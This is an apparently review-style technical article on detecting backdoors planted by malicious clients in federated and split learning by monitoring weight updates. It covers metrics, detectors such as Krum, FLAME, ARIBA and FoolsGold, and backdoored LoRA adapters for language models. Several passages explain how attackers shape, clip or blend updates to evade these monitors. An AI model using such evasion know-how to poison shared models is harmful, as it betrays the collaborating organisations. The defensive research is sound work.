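# Detecting backdoors by monitoring model weights in federated and split learning

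## What is being monitored, and who can see it?

Several organisations or devices can train one neural network together without pooling their data. Each participant, called a client, does part of the training on its own data, while a server coordinates the work. The two main ways to do this are federated learning, in which every client trains a copy of the whole network, and split learning, in which the client and the server each hold some of its layers. Typical uses are training a network across hospitals that are not allowed to exchange patient records, and training phone keyboards to predict the next word.

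Since only the client sees its data, nobody else can check what it is training the network to do. A dishonest client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a certain trigger. One family of defences monitors the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and compares how they change with how they would change in honest training. How well this can work depends first on which weights the server can see.

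### One round of federated learning

Federated learning got its name and its usual algorithm at Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, described training that proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights, $w_t$. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples and sends back new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what it receives, and clients with more data count for more:

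$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the round's clients. The result goes to the next selection of clients, and the process repeats.

Most monitors look at the update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is the client's new weights minus the weights it started from. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) use this definition in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* for FedMAST, a recent federated detector. Averaging the clients' new weights gives the same result as adding their average update to the old weights. Suppose two clients with 600 and 200 examples both receive a weight of 0.50 and return 0.54 and 0.46. Their updates are +0.04 and −0.04, so the average weighted by number of examples is +0.02 and the new weight is 0.52. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that this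 weighting is a weak point because a client can lie about how much data it has.

All clients in a round start from the same weights because averaging needs a shared start. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starts, the result performed badly, but averaging two networks with a shared start gave a better network than either original. The shared start also helps a monitor, since any difference between two updates then comes from the clients' data and training.

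Honest clients' data can differ a lot, though. One person's photographs or messages do not represent everybody's, and researchers call such uneven data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Experiments simulate it by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) assigned each client a main class. At the default setting for a ten-class dataset, a client drew 80% of its examples from all classes and the other 20% from its main class only, so the main class made up about 28% of its data instead of 10%. Honest updates from such clients differ, and a monitor has to tolerate those differences.

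### One client's turn in split learning

A phone or a small clinic may lack the computing power to train a whole network. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed cutting the network between two layers and giving the larger part to a server, an approach called split learning. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reported a comparison with 100 clients in which each client needed 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations under split learning and 29.4 trillion under federated learning.

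The form that matters most for weight monitoring is U-shaped split learning, in which the network has three parts. The client holds the first layers (the head) and the last layers (the tail), and the server holds everything between them (the backbone). Rieger and colleagues describe a client's turn as follows:

1. The client passes its private examples through the head and sends the resulting activations to the server. These activations are the embedding, which many papers call "smashed data".
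2. The server passes the embedding through the backbone and returns the output.
3. The client passes that output through the tail, obtains predictions, and compares them with the true labels to compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions are.
4. Gradients then travel the other way. A gradient tells how the loss would change if a given number in the network changed slightly. The client computes gradients for the tail and sends the server those at the second cut. The server works back through the backbone and sends the client those at the first cut, and the client finishes with the head.
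5. When its training is over, the client hands its head and tail to the next client, who starts from them. The changed backbone stays on the server.

Gupta and Raskar showed that training a network split in this way gives a result identical to training it on one machine, provided the starting weights and the order of the data are the same. The server can observe a client's work only through the traffic at the two cuts and the change in the backbone. It never sees the head, the tail, the examples or the labels.

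Other forms of split learning place the cuts or the data differently. In vanilla split learning, which has one cut, the client sends its embedding and the labels to the server, which computes the loss. The next client receives the current client's layers either directly or as an encrypted file that the server may store but cannot read. Vepakomma and colleagues recommend the U-shape when the labels are sensitive, such as a patient's disease status.

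In vertical split learning, the clients hold different information about the same cases. For example, a radiology centre might have a group of patients' scans, and a pathology laboratory might have their test results. Each client runs its own first layers, and the server combines the resulting embeddings. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the server also owns the labels and trains the top layers, and all clients work in parallel.

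Federated split learning still divides the model between clients and server, but clients no longer have to train one after another. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) uses two servers. The main server receives the embeddings and labels and trains the later layers, while the fed server averages the clients' early layers, as in federated learning. In the first variant, the main server runs its layers separately for each client before averaging, so it has a separate result for every client. Neither server receives both halves of a client's contribution. That protection depends on keeping the two servers separate, which some designs don't do. In the pipeline of *Federated Split Learning with Improved Communication and Storage Efficiency* (2025), one server receives the embeddings, the labels and the clients' layers.

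### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored image classifier might recognise cars, birds and ships as well as any other, except that it labels a car as a bird whenever the car stands in front of a striped background. The stripes are the trigger and "bird" is the attacker's target. If $F$ is the honest model and $F^*$ the backdoored one, the attacker wants

$$F^*(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the target label} & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

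The threat to federated learning dates from 2018, when *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues) showed that a single participant can put such a behaviour into the shared model. The striped background, one of the paper's examples, is a semantic trigger, meaning that it occurs in the scene itself and nobody has to edit the picture. The attacker can instead use a pixel trigger, such as a small coloured rectangle added to the image.

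Two numbers describe an attack's result. The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. The attacker wants both to be high. A defender wants the attack success rate near zero and main-task accuracy about what it would be without any defence, since a monitor that discards too many honest updates can itself ruin the model.

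Main-task accuracy is a very poor indicator of whether a backdoor is present. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 12 cars in front of striped walls in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A model that got all 12 wrong would lose 0.02 percentage points of accuracy.

A clean model does not always have an attack success rate of zero. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, an attack that had failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images really were birds, the attack's target label. Rieger and colleagues' definition excludes inputs whose true label is already the target, but an ordinary mistake still counts as a success if the model predicts the target label. A residual rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

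### Who is honest

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that with millions of participants, no operator can be sure that every one is honest. Defence papers therefore assume that an attacker fully controls some clients, including their data, labels and training procedure, and that these clients may work together. In U-shaped split learning, the attacker can also change the loss at will, because the client computes it.

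The server's operator is assumed to follow the protocol and want a good model, but has no access to client data. Rieger and colleagues justify trusting the server more than the clients by noting that client devices are mostly anonymous, whereas the server's operator has a reputation to lose. A malicious server is a separate problem. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) tested two attacks by such a server and found split learning highly resistant to both.

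Most of these defences also need the attackers to be a minority. The federated defence *FedSurrogate* (2026) requires that fewer than half the clients be malicious. Rieger and colleagues allow at most $N/2 - 1$ malicious clients out of $N$, or four out of ten, for example. Dou and colleagues instead require most training examples to be clean, whoever supplies them. Such conditions are needed because a server without trustworthy data of its own often has to learn what is normal from the clients, and if most of them are malicious, it will learn to treat malicious behaviour as normal.

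The papers differ more on what the attacker knows. Rieger and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who knows the detector and adjusts its behaviour to look normal to it. Subramanian and colleagues assume an attacker who can adapt to their detector's structure but can't see the honest clients' current updates or the server's thresholds and stored history. Good results against the second attacker may not hold against one who can see more.

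### Weights, gradients and the server's view

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, a 2025 survey by Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, divides detection methods into two kinds. Gradient or update monitoring looks for abnormal variation in the messages between clients and server. Weight anomaly detection tracks the weights themselves by "monitoring deviations from expected parameters". Shabbir and colleagues consider it particularly useful against backdoors, although the only weight-based system they cite for this is SafeSplit, Rieger and colleagues' monitor for the U-shaped backbone. They note that both kinds of detection rely on an accurate profile of normal training, which provides the expected weights or updates used as a baseline, and that an attacker who manipulates updates subtly may escape detection.

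If a client takes a single training step with step size $\eta$, its update is $-\eta$ times its gradient, so anyone who has one can compute the other. But clients usually take many steps. In McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, 20 passes over 600 images in batches of 50 made 240 steps, and each gradient was computed at the weights the previous step had produced. The update gives only the net change in the weights, and the separate gradients cannot be recovered from it. The survey's grouping of updates with gradients therefore fits federated learning poorly, since a federated update is a difference between two sets of weights and a monitor that reads it is a weight monitor.

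The two kinds of monitoring are easier to tell apart in split learning, where the client sometimes monitors the server. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) gives clients a way to detect whether the server is steering their layers towards another task in order to steal their data. *SplitOut* (2023) describes another way to detect this, by comparing the gradients the server sends with gradients from honest training. A weight monitor for backdoors, by contrast, usually runs on the server and, after a client has finished training, examines how the training changed the weights it has access to.

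| Arrangement | Weights the server sees | Activations the server sees | Client inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The whole network, from each selected client | None | Neither |
| Vanilla split learning | Its own later layers | Embeddings | Labels only |
| U-shaped split learning | The backbone | Embeddings and the backbone's output | Neither |
| Vertical split learning | Its own top layers | Embeddings from every client | No inputs; the server owns the labels |
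| Federated split learning, two servers | Main server: later layers. Fed server: clients' early layers | Main server: embeddings. Fed server: none | Main server: labels only. Fed server: neither |
| Federated split learning, one server | Both early and later layers | Embeddings | Labels only |

Federated learning exposes the most information to a weight monitor, unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Vertical split learning exposes little. Every training example combines embeddings from all the clients, so a change in the top layers can't be attributed to a single client. Dou and colleagues therefore filter embeddings instead of weights.

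In the U-shaped case, how much of the model the server can monitor depends on where the network is cut. Rieger and colleagues report that in ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the backbone holds 99.9% of about 11.2 million weights, so the server can see almost all of them. In VGG11, an older design, the backbone holds 69% of 13.4 million weights, because nearly a third are in the tail, which the server cannot see.

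## Why would a backdoor leave a mark in the weights?

Weight monitoring relies on the hypothesis that training a backdoor into a network moves some weights unusually far or in an unusual direction. Honest clients train the network to label a car as a car, whatever is behind it. A client who plants the striped-wall backdoor trains it to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. This contradicts what the network has learned so far, which is why the change in weights should be unusual. Mi, Sun and colleagues give the usual form of the argument in *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022): clients who train for the same objective on similar data should send similar updates, and a client with altered data and a different objective should not.

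But the attacker also wants main-task accuracy to stay high, so a malicious client keeps training on ordinary examples too. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* that this makes its update statistically similar to an honest one. Any mark the backdoor leaves is mixed with the effects of a good deal of normal training.

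### Length and direction

The simplest measurements treat an update as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight. The length of the arrow is the norm. If $\Delta_{i,m}$ is the change that client $i$ made to weight $m$, and the network has $d$ weights, then

$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{d} \Delta_{i,m}^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

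$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\sum_m \Delta_{i,m}\,\Delta_{j,m}}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Many detectors use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus this number. The pairwise distance, $\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$, depends on both length and direction.

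Some detectors apply these formulas to each client's complete new weights instead of its update. The pairwise distance is the same either way because the shared starting weights cancel, but the cosine changes. For example, the updates (1.0, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.41. If both clients started from (10, 10), the cosine between their new weights is 0.997, because the starting weights make up most of both vectors.

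Suppose a network has only two weights and five clients send updates. A, B and C are honest and have similar data. D is honest too, but its data are unusual. E is malicious. The table gives each client's average cosine similarity and average distance to the other four.

| Client | Update | Norm | Mean cosine | Mean distance | Mean distance with norms capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
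| B | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| C | (1.1, 0.0) | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| D | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.95 | 0.52 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| E | (2.4, 1.8) | 3.00 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 0.54 |

A server could detect E by its norm of 3. But servers often clip updates, shrinking any that exceed a certain norm, so that no client can dominate the average. With a cap of 1, E becomes (0.8, 0.6) and its norm no longer stands out. Clipping doesn't change E's direction, which lies between D's and everyone else's, so E is fairly close to all the others. Its mean cosine is 0.85, while D's is 0.52. A cosine test would therefore reject D, the honest client, and pass E, the malicious one. After clipping, a distance test would make the same mistake. If the server then averaged A, B, C and the clipped E, two-thirds of the change in the second weight would come from E.

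Checking norms before clipping would catch E, but an attacker could simply send (0.8, 0.6) instead. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) describes three kinds of backdoored model that a server may receive. A heavily trained one points away from the honest models, and a scaled-up one points in roughly the right direction but is too long. An attacker who constrains the training can also produce a model with an ordinary direction and length. Measuring direction and length over the whole network will not expose this third kind, so several researchers have looked at smaller parts of the network.

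### Which weights carry the mark

Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, worked out where a false label should push hardest. The argument uses a network with a single output between 0 and 1 and a loss based on squared error. The last layer has ordinary weights, each of which multiplies a signal from the layer before, and a bias, a number that the layer adds whatever the input. For a batch of $N$ examples, the gradient for the bias is

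$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_n - y_n)\, g'(a_n)$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction, $y_n$ the label, and $g'(a_n)$ the slope of the output function at that point. The gradient for an ordinary weight has a further factor, the incoming signal, which can be small or zero. The bias therefore feels the error most directly.

If a network outputs 0.9 as its confidence that a picture of a car shows a car, the slope of the sigmoid, the usual output function, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A correct label of 1 then contributes −0.1 × 0.09 = −0.009 to the sum, while a false label of 0 contributes 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which is nine times as large and has the opposite sign.

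Bilgin tested the prediction with ten clients, uneven data from CIFAR-10 and a small image classifier. One client labelled cars with a stripe as birds, and these pictures made up a third of its data. Bilgin compared every client's new weights with the shared ones after each round. Only the malicious client's final-layer biases looked abnormal, and they stood out for about seven rounds before blending in with the rest. When two clients shared the same amount of poisoned data, the difference disappeared by about round five. With five malicious clients out of ten, it never appeared, as one would expect when the attackers are no longer a minority.

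The first of these runs left the clearest mark, but it is weaker evidence because the backdoor hardly took hold in the shared model. A run with ten times the learning rate (the step size in training) is more convincing, because the backdoor succeeded fully and the malicious client's biases still fluctuated abnormally in most rounds. All of this evidence comes from one small network and an attacker who only mislabeled images.

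Mi and colleagues looked in a different place, the convolutional kernels. These are small grids of weights that each respond to a local feature of an image, such as an edge. Mi and colleagues argue that a network builds its view of the whole from such local features, so a backdoor should show up as many small differences among the kernels even when the update as a whole looks acceptable. Their detector, ARIBA, has four steps:

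1. The server subtracts the average update from every client's update, which makes the differences easier to see.
2. It picks one convolutional layer and cuts each client's update for that layer into fragments, one per kernel.
3. It pools the fragments of all clients and computes how far each one, $x$, lies from the average fragment, $\mu$. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how fragments normally vary. A deviation counts for more if it goes in a direction in which fragments seldom differ.
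4. It marks the most distant fragments as outliers, counts them for each client and discards the clients with the most.

The test had 50 clients, five of them malicious, and the server discarded ten to be safe. Each of three kinds of backdoor was tested on 30 images. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 90% for a backdoor tied to particular images, 83% for one triggered by a pixel pattern, and 67% for a semantic one. With ARIBA, the rates fell to 13%, 0% and 23%. The server had discarded all five malicious clients in each case, so Mi and colleagues attributed the remaining successes to ordinary errors. Main-task accuracy rose slightly in all three cases, for example from 71.3% to 72.9% with the semantic backdoor.

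It is unclear how much these results depend on the fragments, because the attackers had multiplied their updates by ten to survive the averaging, and Mi and colleagues' comparison shows that a plain check of norms also catches such attacks. In their harder tests, which are more informative, ARIBA still found every malicious client when the attacker's training included a term meant to hide the update from some chosen measurement. It missed some malicious clients only when they scaled their updates so little that the backdoor barely worked.

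However, discarding ten clients when five are malicious means rejecting at least five of the 45 honest ones, or 11%, in every round. Mi and colleagues also report a "confidence" of 0.79 to 0.95, which they define as the share of all marked fragments that belong to malicious clients. With five malicious clients and enough marks for ten clients, that share can't exceed one half, so the reported values don't fit the definition and are hard to interpret.

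Bilgin found the mark in the last layer, whereas ARIBA worked with every convolutional layer that Mi and colleagues tried and separated the clients best in the middle of the network. No single place seems to be right for all networks and attacks, but both results suggest that a backdoor can be detectable in part of the network even when it is hidden in the network as a whole. *FedSurrogate* starts from earlier work showing that backdoor attacks concentrate their poison in a small subset of layers, and it compares the clients' directions one layer at a time.

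A backdoor that changes only a few weights can be easier to detect in those weights than in the whole update. Suppose honest training changes each of a million weights by about 0.001, which gives an update with a norm of about 1. If a backdoor moves ten of those weights by 0.1, the norm of the whole update rises only to about 1.05, and honest clients with uneven data differ by more than that. The norm of the change to those ten weights alone is a hundred times larger than usual.

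### Patterns inside an update

A detector usually doesn't know in advance which ten weights to look at. Several further measurements therefore describe the internal pattern of an update.

Sign agreement asks whether a client moved its weights up or down as the others did. For each weight, the server takes a vote on the direction of change, $p_m = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,m})\right)$, where sgn is +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. Xu and colleagues then look at the set $T_i$ of the $k$ weights that client $i$ changed most and compute the share that agrees with the vote:

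$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\bigl|\{\, m \in T_i : \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,m}) = p_m \,\}\bigr|$$

If 90 of a client's 100 largest changes go the way the majority went, $\rho_i$ is 0.9. The measurement excludes smaller changes because a large network has many unimportant weights, whose signs would dominate the result. It is useful only when there are many weights. In the two-weight example, the weight each client changed most went up for everyone, so sign agreement would not expose E either.

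The discrete cosine transform comes from signal processing and underlies common forms of image compression. It treats a row of numbers as a signal and rewrites it as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. For $N$ numbers $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the strength of wave $k$ is

$$X_k = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(2n+1)}{2N}\right), \qquad c_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad c_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k \geq 1$$

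The four weights (4, 3, 2, 1) become (5.00, 2.23, 0.00, 0.16). The first coefficient reflects their average, and the second reflects the steady fall from left to right. These two low-frequency coefficients carry 99.9% of the signal's energy (the sum of the squares). Reordering the same weights as (4, 1, 3, 2) gives (5.00, 0.77, 1.00, 1.85), with much more of the energy in the high-frequency coefficients.

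In *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) compare clients by their low-frequency coefficients, using a two-dimensional version of the transform. They reason that a trigger forces the network to learn an artificial correlation, which adds a pattern to the weights and shifts their energy between frequencies. They focus on low frequencies because most of the energy in the weights lies there and because networks learn low frequencies first. The second reason is weaker, because it concerns the function a network computes, not the arrangement of its weights. That arrangement is partly arbitrary, since reordering the neurons in a layer need not change what the network does. Comparing coefficients between clients is still legitimate, because all clients start from the same network and so have their neurons in the same order.

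Other measurements use the fact that the weights between two layers form a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, in each of which all the rows are multiples of one row. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$ are the strengths of these patterns. A backdoor is a simple rule that ties one trigger to one answer, so a single strong pattern might be enough to store it. The share of the top singular value, $R$, and the spectral entropy, $H$, both show whether one pattern dominates:

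$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j \quad \text{with } q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

With singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the largest value's share of the sum is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.94. With four equal values, the share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. The share rises and the entropy falls as the values become more concentrated.

Kurtosis ignores the arrangement and asks whether a few weights changed far more than the rest:

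$$K = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\Delta_{i,m} - \bar{\Delta}_i}{s_i}\right)^4$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_i$ is the average change and $s_i$ is the standard deviation. Changes that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If only one of 100 weights changes, the kurtosis is 98.

The most direct comparison of how well such measurements work on their own comes from outside federated learning. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and share to adapt a finished language model. It scored each measurement by the chance that it ranks a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across three model families, the norm scored 0.57 to 0.61, the top singular value's share 0.75 to 0.83, entropy 0.75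 to 0.82 and kurtosis 0.79 to 0.98. Layers near the output gave a much clearer signal than early ones. A classifier that combined several measurements made no errors on 100 new adapters per family.

Norms can still be useful. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated its backdoored adapters from its clean ones. But an adapter's norm also depends on what it was trained on and for how long, so the choice of clean adapters for comparison probably matters a lot.

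Even the direction of the deviation varies. The backdoored adapters in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study had more concentrated singular values than clean ones, but FedMAST's spectral score rises when a client's updates are less concentrated than other clients'. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, that score flagged 89% of the malicious updates from an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer, while none of the detector's main structural and historical scores flagged more than 1.8%. Against 3DFed, an attack by several coordinated clients, the spectral score flagged nothing and the others caught every update. The hypothesis that a backdoor will make something in the weights deviate seems right, but it does not predict which property will deviate.

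### When the mark is faint

A client that poisons only a little of its data leaves a small mark, because training averages the gradient over many examples. In the earlier example of a network that gives each car 0.9, a batch of correctly labelled cars yields a bias gradient of −0.009. If a third of the labels are false, the gradient becomes +0.021, which is clearly different. If one in fifty is false, it is −0.0072, and ordinary variation between clients could easily hide that change. Bilgin's experiments followed this pattern. When all its data was poisoned, the malicious client stood out in every round. With a tenth poisoned, it stood out for about six rounds, and with a fiftieth, the deviations were much smaller throughout.

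The adapters show the same effect. For one model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest pattern in the update, listed the 20 words it favoured most, and looked for the attacker's planned output among them. They counted an absent word as rank 21. The average rank was 4.75 with 5% of the training data poisoned, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%, so at 1% the output was usually missing from the list. Their classifier still worked on these adapters, but it had learned from 100 known backdoored examples for each model family, and a federated server usually has no such examples.

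Rare but honest data cause the opposite error, making an honest client look malicious. The gradient depends on how far the prediction is from the label, not on why they differ. If a clinic's patients have a disease that no other clinic sees, the shared model will be confidently wrong about them, and a correct label will contribute the same 0.081 as the attacker's false one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven data can lead a server to confuse malicious updates with those of honest clients who hold unusual examples. A rare trigger makes this problem worse, because few honest clients have pictures that counteract the attacker's.

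How visible a backdoor is in the weights also depends on the stage of training. Honest updates become very short as the model converges, and Xu and colleagues argue that their norms then become less informative. They prefer directions and signs partly because these do not shrink with the updates. A malicious client that scales up its update at this stage is still conspicuous, as the attackers in Mi and colleagues' main test were. But it may not need to scale up once the shared model classifies the striped cars as birds. The attacker's false labels then match the model's predictions, so the error term in the gradient is close to zero and the backdoor examples add little to the update. Bilgin concludes that a malicious client is likely to look abnormal while it is inserting a backdoor and ordinary while it is only maintaining one. A monitor that misses the early rounds may therefore find nothing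 unusual later, even though the backdoor works.

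## What are the weights expected to look like?

A server can interpret a norm of 3 or a cosine of 0.5 only by comparing it with a baseline, the weights or updates that honest training would have produced. The server can't compute this exactly without the clients' data, so it must estimate the baseline from other clients' updates, the last shared model, the same client's past updates, a small clean dataset, or a model trained to recognise normal updates.

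Every estimate of what the weights should look like depends on an assumption about honest clients or attackers. In their 2023 survey, Nguyen and colleagues criticise backdoor defences for being based mostly on observations and assumptions, so that they work against known attacks but an attacker who knows the defence can evade it. This criticism largely applies to the best-known detectors.

### The other clients in the same round

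The oldest of these methods, Krum, was designed to let training survive machines that crash or send arbitrary values, not to detect backdoors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a weighted average with fixed weights can't tolerate even one such machine, which can send a vector that gives the average any value. Picking the update closest to all the others can also fail if there are two or more attackers, because some can pull the centre away with extreme updates while another sends an update at the new centre, which is then picked.

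Krum therefore ignores distant updates. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, each client gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to client $i$'s. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

For the five clients in the earlier two-weight example, with $f = 1$, each score is the sum of two squared distances. A scores 0.04, B and C 0.10 each, D 1.98 and the malicious E 9.66. If E sends the shorter update (0.8, 0.6) instead, its score falls to 0.46 and D's to 1.19. Krum still uses only A's update, so the model learns nothing from D, the honest client with unusual data. If Multi-Krum drops only the client with the highest score, it rejects D and includes E in the average.

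Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee shows how similar honest clients need to be. It requires $2f + 2 < n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and $g$, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with the number of clients. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36, so the condition requires the typical distance to be less than 3% of the length of $g$. For clients with uneven data, the distance will be much larger. The condition also gets harder to meet as training converges, because $g$ shrinks while the differences between clients remain.

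*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that, for a slightly adapted Krum, the squared distance between the selected update and the honest average is at most $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ times the variance of the honest updates, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers. With 100 clients, the factor is 6.75 for ten attackers, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. The server seldom knows $f$, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses Krum when the server uses an estimate instead. Its bound also grows with the spread of the honest updates. Neither bound rules out a backdoor small enough to fit within it.

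FLAME is a defence that Nguyen and colleagues built specifically against backdoors. It handles each round in three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two clients' new weights. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, then looks for a dense group containing more than half the clients, and the server discards everyone outside it.
2. The server takes the median norm of all the updates, $S_t$, and shortens any remaining update that exceeds it: $\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min(1, S_t/\lVert \Delta_i \rVert)$.
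3. It averages the results and adds random noise to every weight. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$, with $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a method that hides the influence of single examples.

Earlier detectors always split the clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one, so they excluded honest clients even when there was no attack. They also failed if attackers planted several different backdoors, since some of the poisoned models could end up in the group they kept. FLAME treats each poisoned model as a separate outlier, so the number of backdoors does not matter.

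The three steps depend on each other. In a test on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 clients, noise alone needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor completely, and main-task accuracy fell to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that noise removes backdoors from linear models, but rely on experiments for neural networks.

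In 2021, FLAME held the attack success rate to zero on word prediction, image classification and network traffic, against an attack that constrains its training to avoid detection. Main-task accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its level without an attack. In the same tests, Krum left the attack success rate at 100% every time, and its main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.7% instead of 92.2%.

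But FLAME's success did not always depend on clustering. When attackers made their models blend in with the honest ones, clustering alone left the backdoor fully working. Even with all three steps running, FLAME was poor at detecting attackers, since fewer than 6% of the clients it rejected were malicious. The attack success rate still fell to zero, so clipping and noise must have stopped the backdoor.

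Recent results for Krum and FLAME are mixed, and some attacks evidently look normal by both methods' measures. *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports nine backdoor success rates for each method on evenly divided data, where comparing clients should be easiest. Krum kept the rate below 6% in six of the nine cases, and FLAME kept it below 5% in the same six. In the other three, the rates were 27%, 51% and 90% with Krum and between 81% and 90% with FLAME.

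### Clients that look too alike

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defense against an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. Sybils share a goal, so their updates should point in more similar directions than those of honest clients, who have different data.

The server adds up each client's updates over time to get a history, $H_i$, and finds the other client whose history is most similar. The client's weight in the average starts from

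$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

A correction reduces the similarity score of an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, replaces each with $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A client with a rescaled weight below about 0.38 therefore loses all influence, and one above about 0.62 keeps full influence. For example, if two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and the honest clients' highest similarity is 0.30, the starting weights are 0.05 for the sybils and 0.70 for the honest clients. Rescaling changes these to 0.07 and 1, and the final weights are 0 and 1.

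Unlike Krum and FLAME, this method doesn't need an honest majority. Fung and colleagues report that it stopped 990 sybils from overpowering ten honest clients. In their tests with five sybils, the attack success rate stayed below 1% however evenly they divided the data. These were label-flipping attacks, which teach the model to misread a whole class, and most tests compared only the clients' current updates, not their past ones. They also found that Multi-Krum did badly on uneven data because it removed the scattered honest clients and kept the tightly grouped sybils.

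FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because no accomplice was sending similar updates. In one such test, it also wrongly penalised an honest client as the attacker's accomplice. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a detector for small numbers of attackers. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, FoolsGold eliminated the backdoor in word prediction, where every Reddit user writes differently, but left the backdoor's success rate at 100% on CIFAR-10 and on network traffic. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) again found it more resistant to sybils than plain averaging, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of clients. FoolsGold seems to have been tested little against the backdoors of 2025 and 2026.

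### The last shared model

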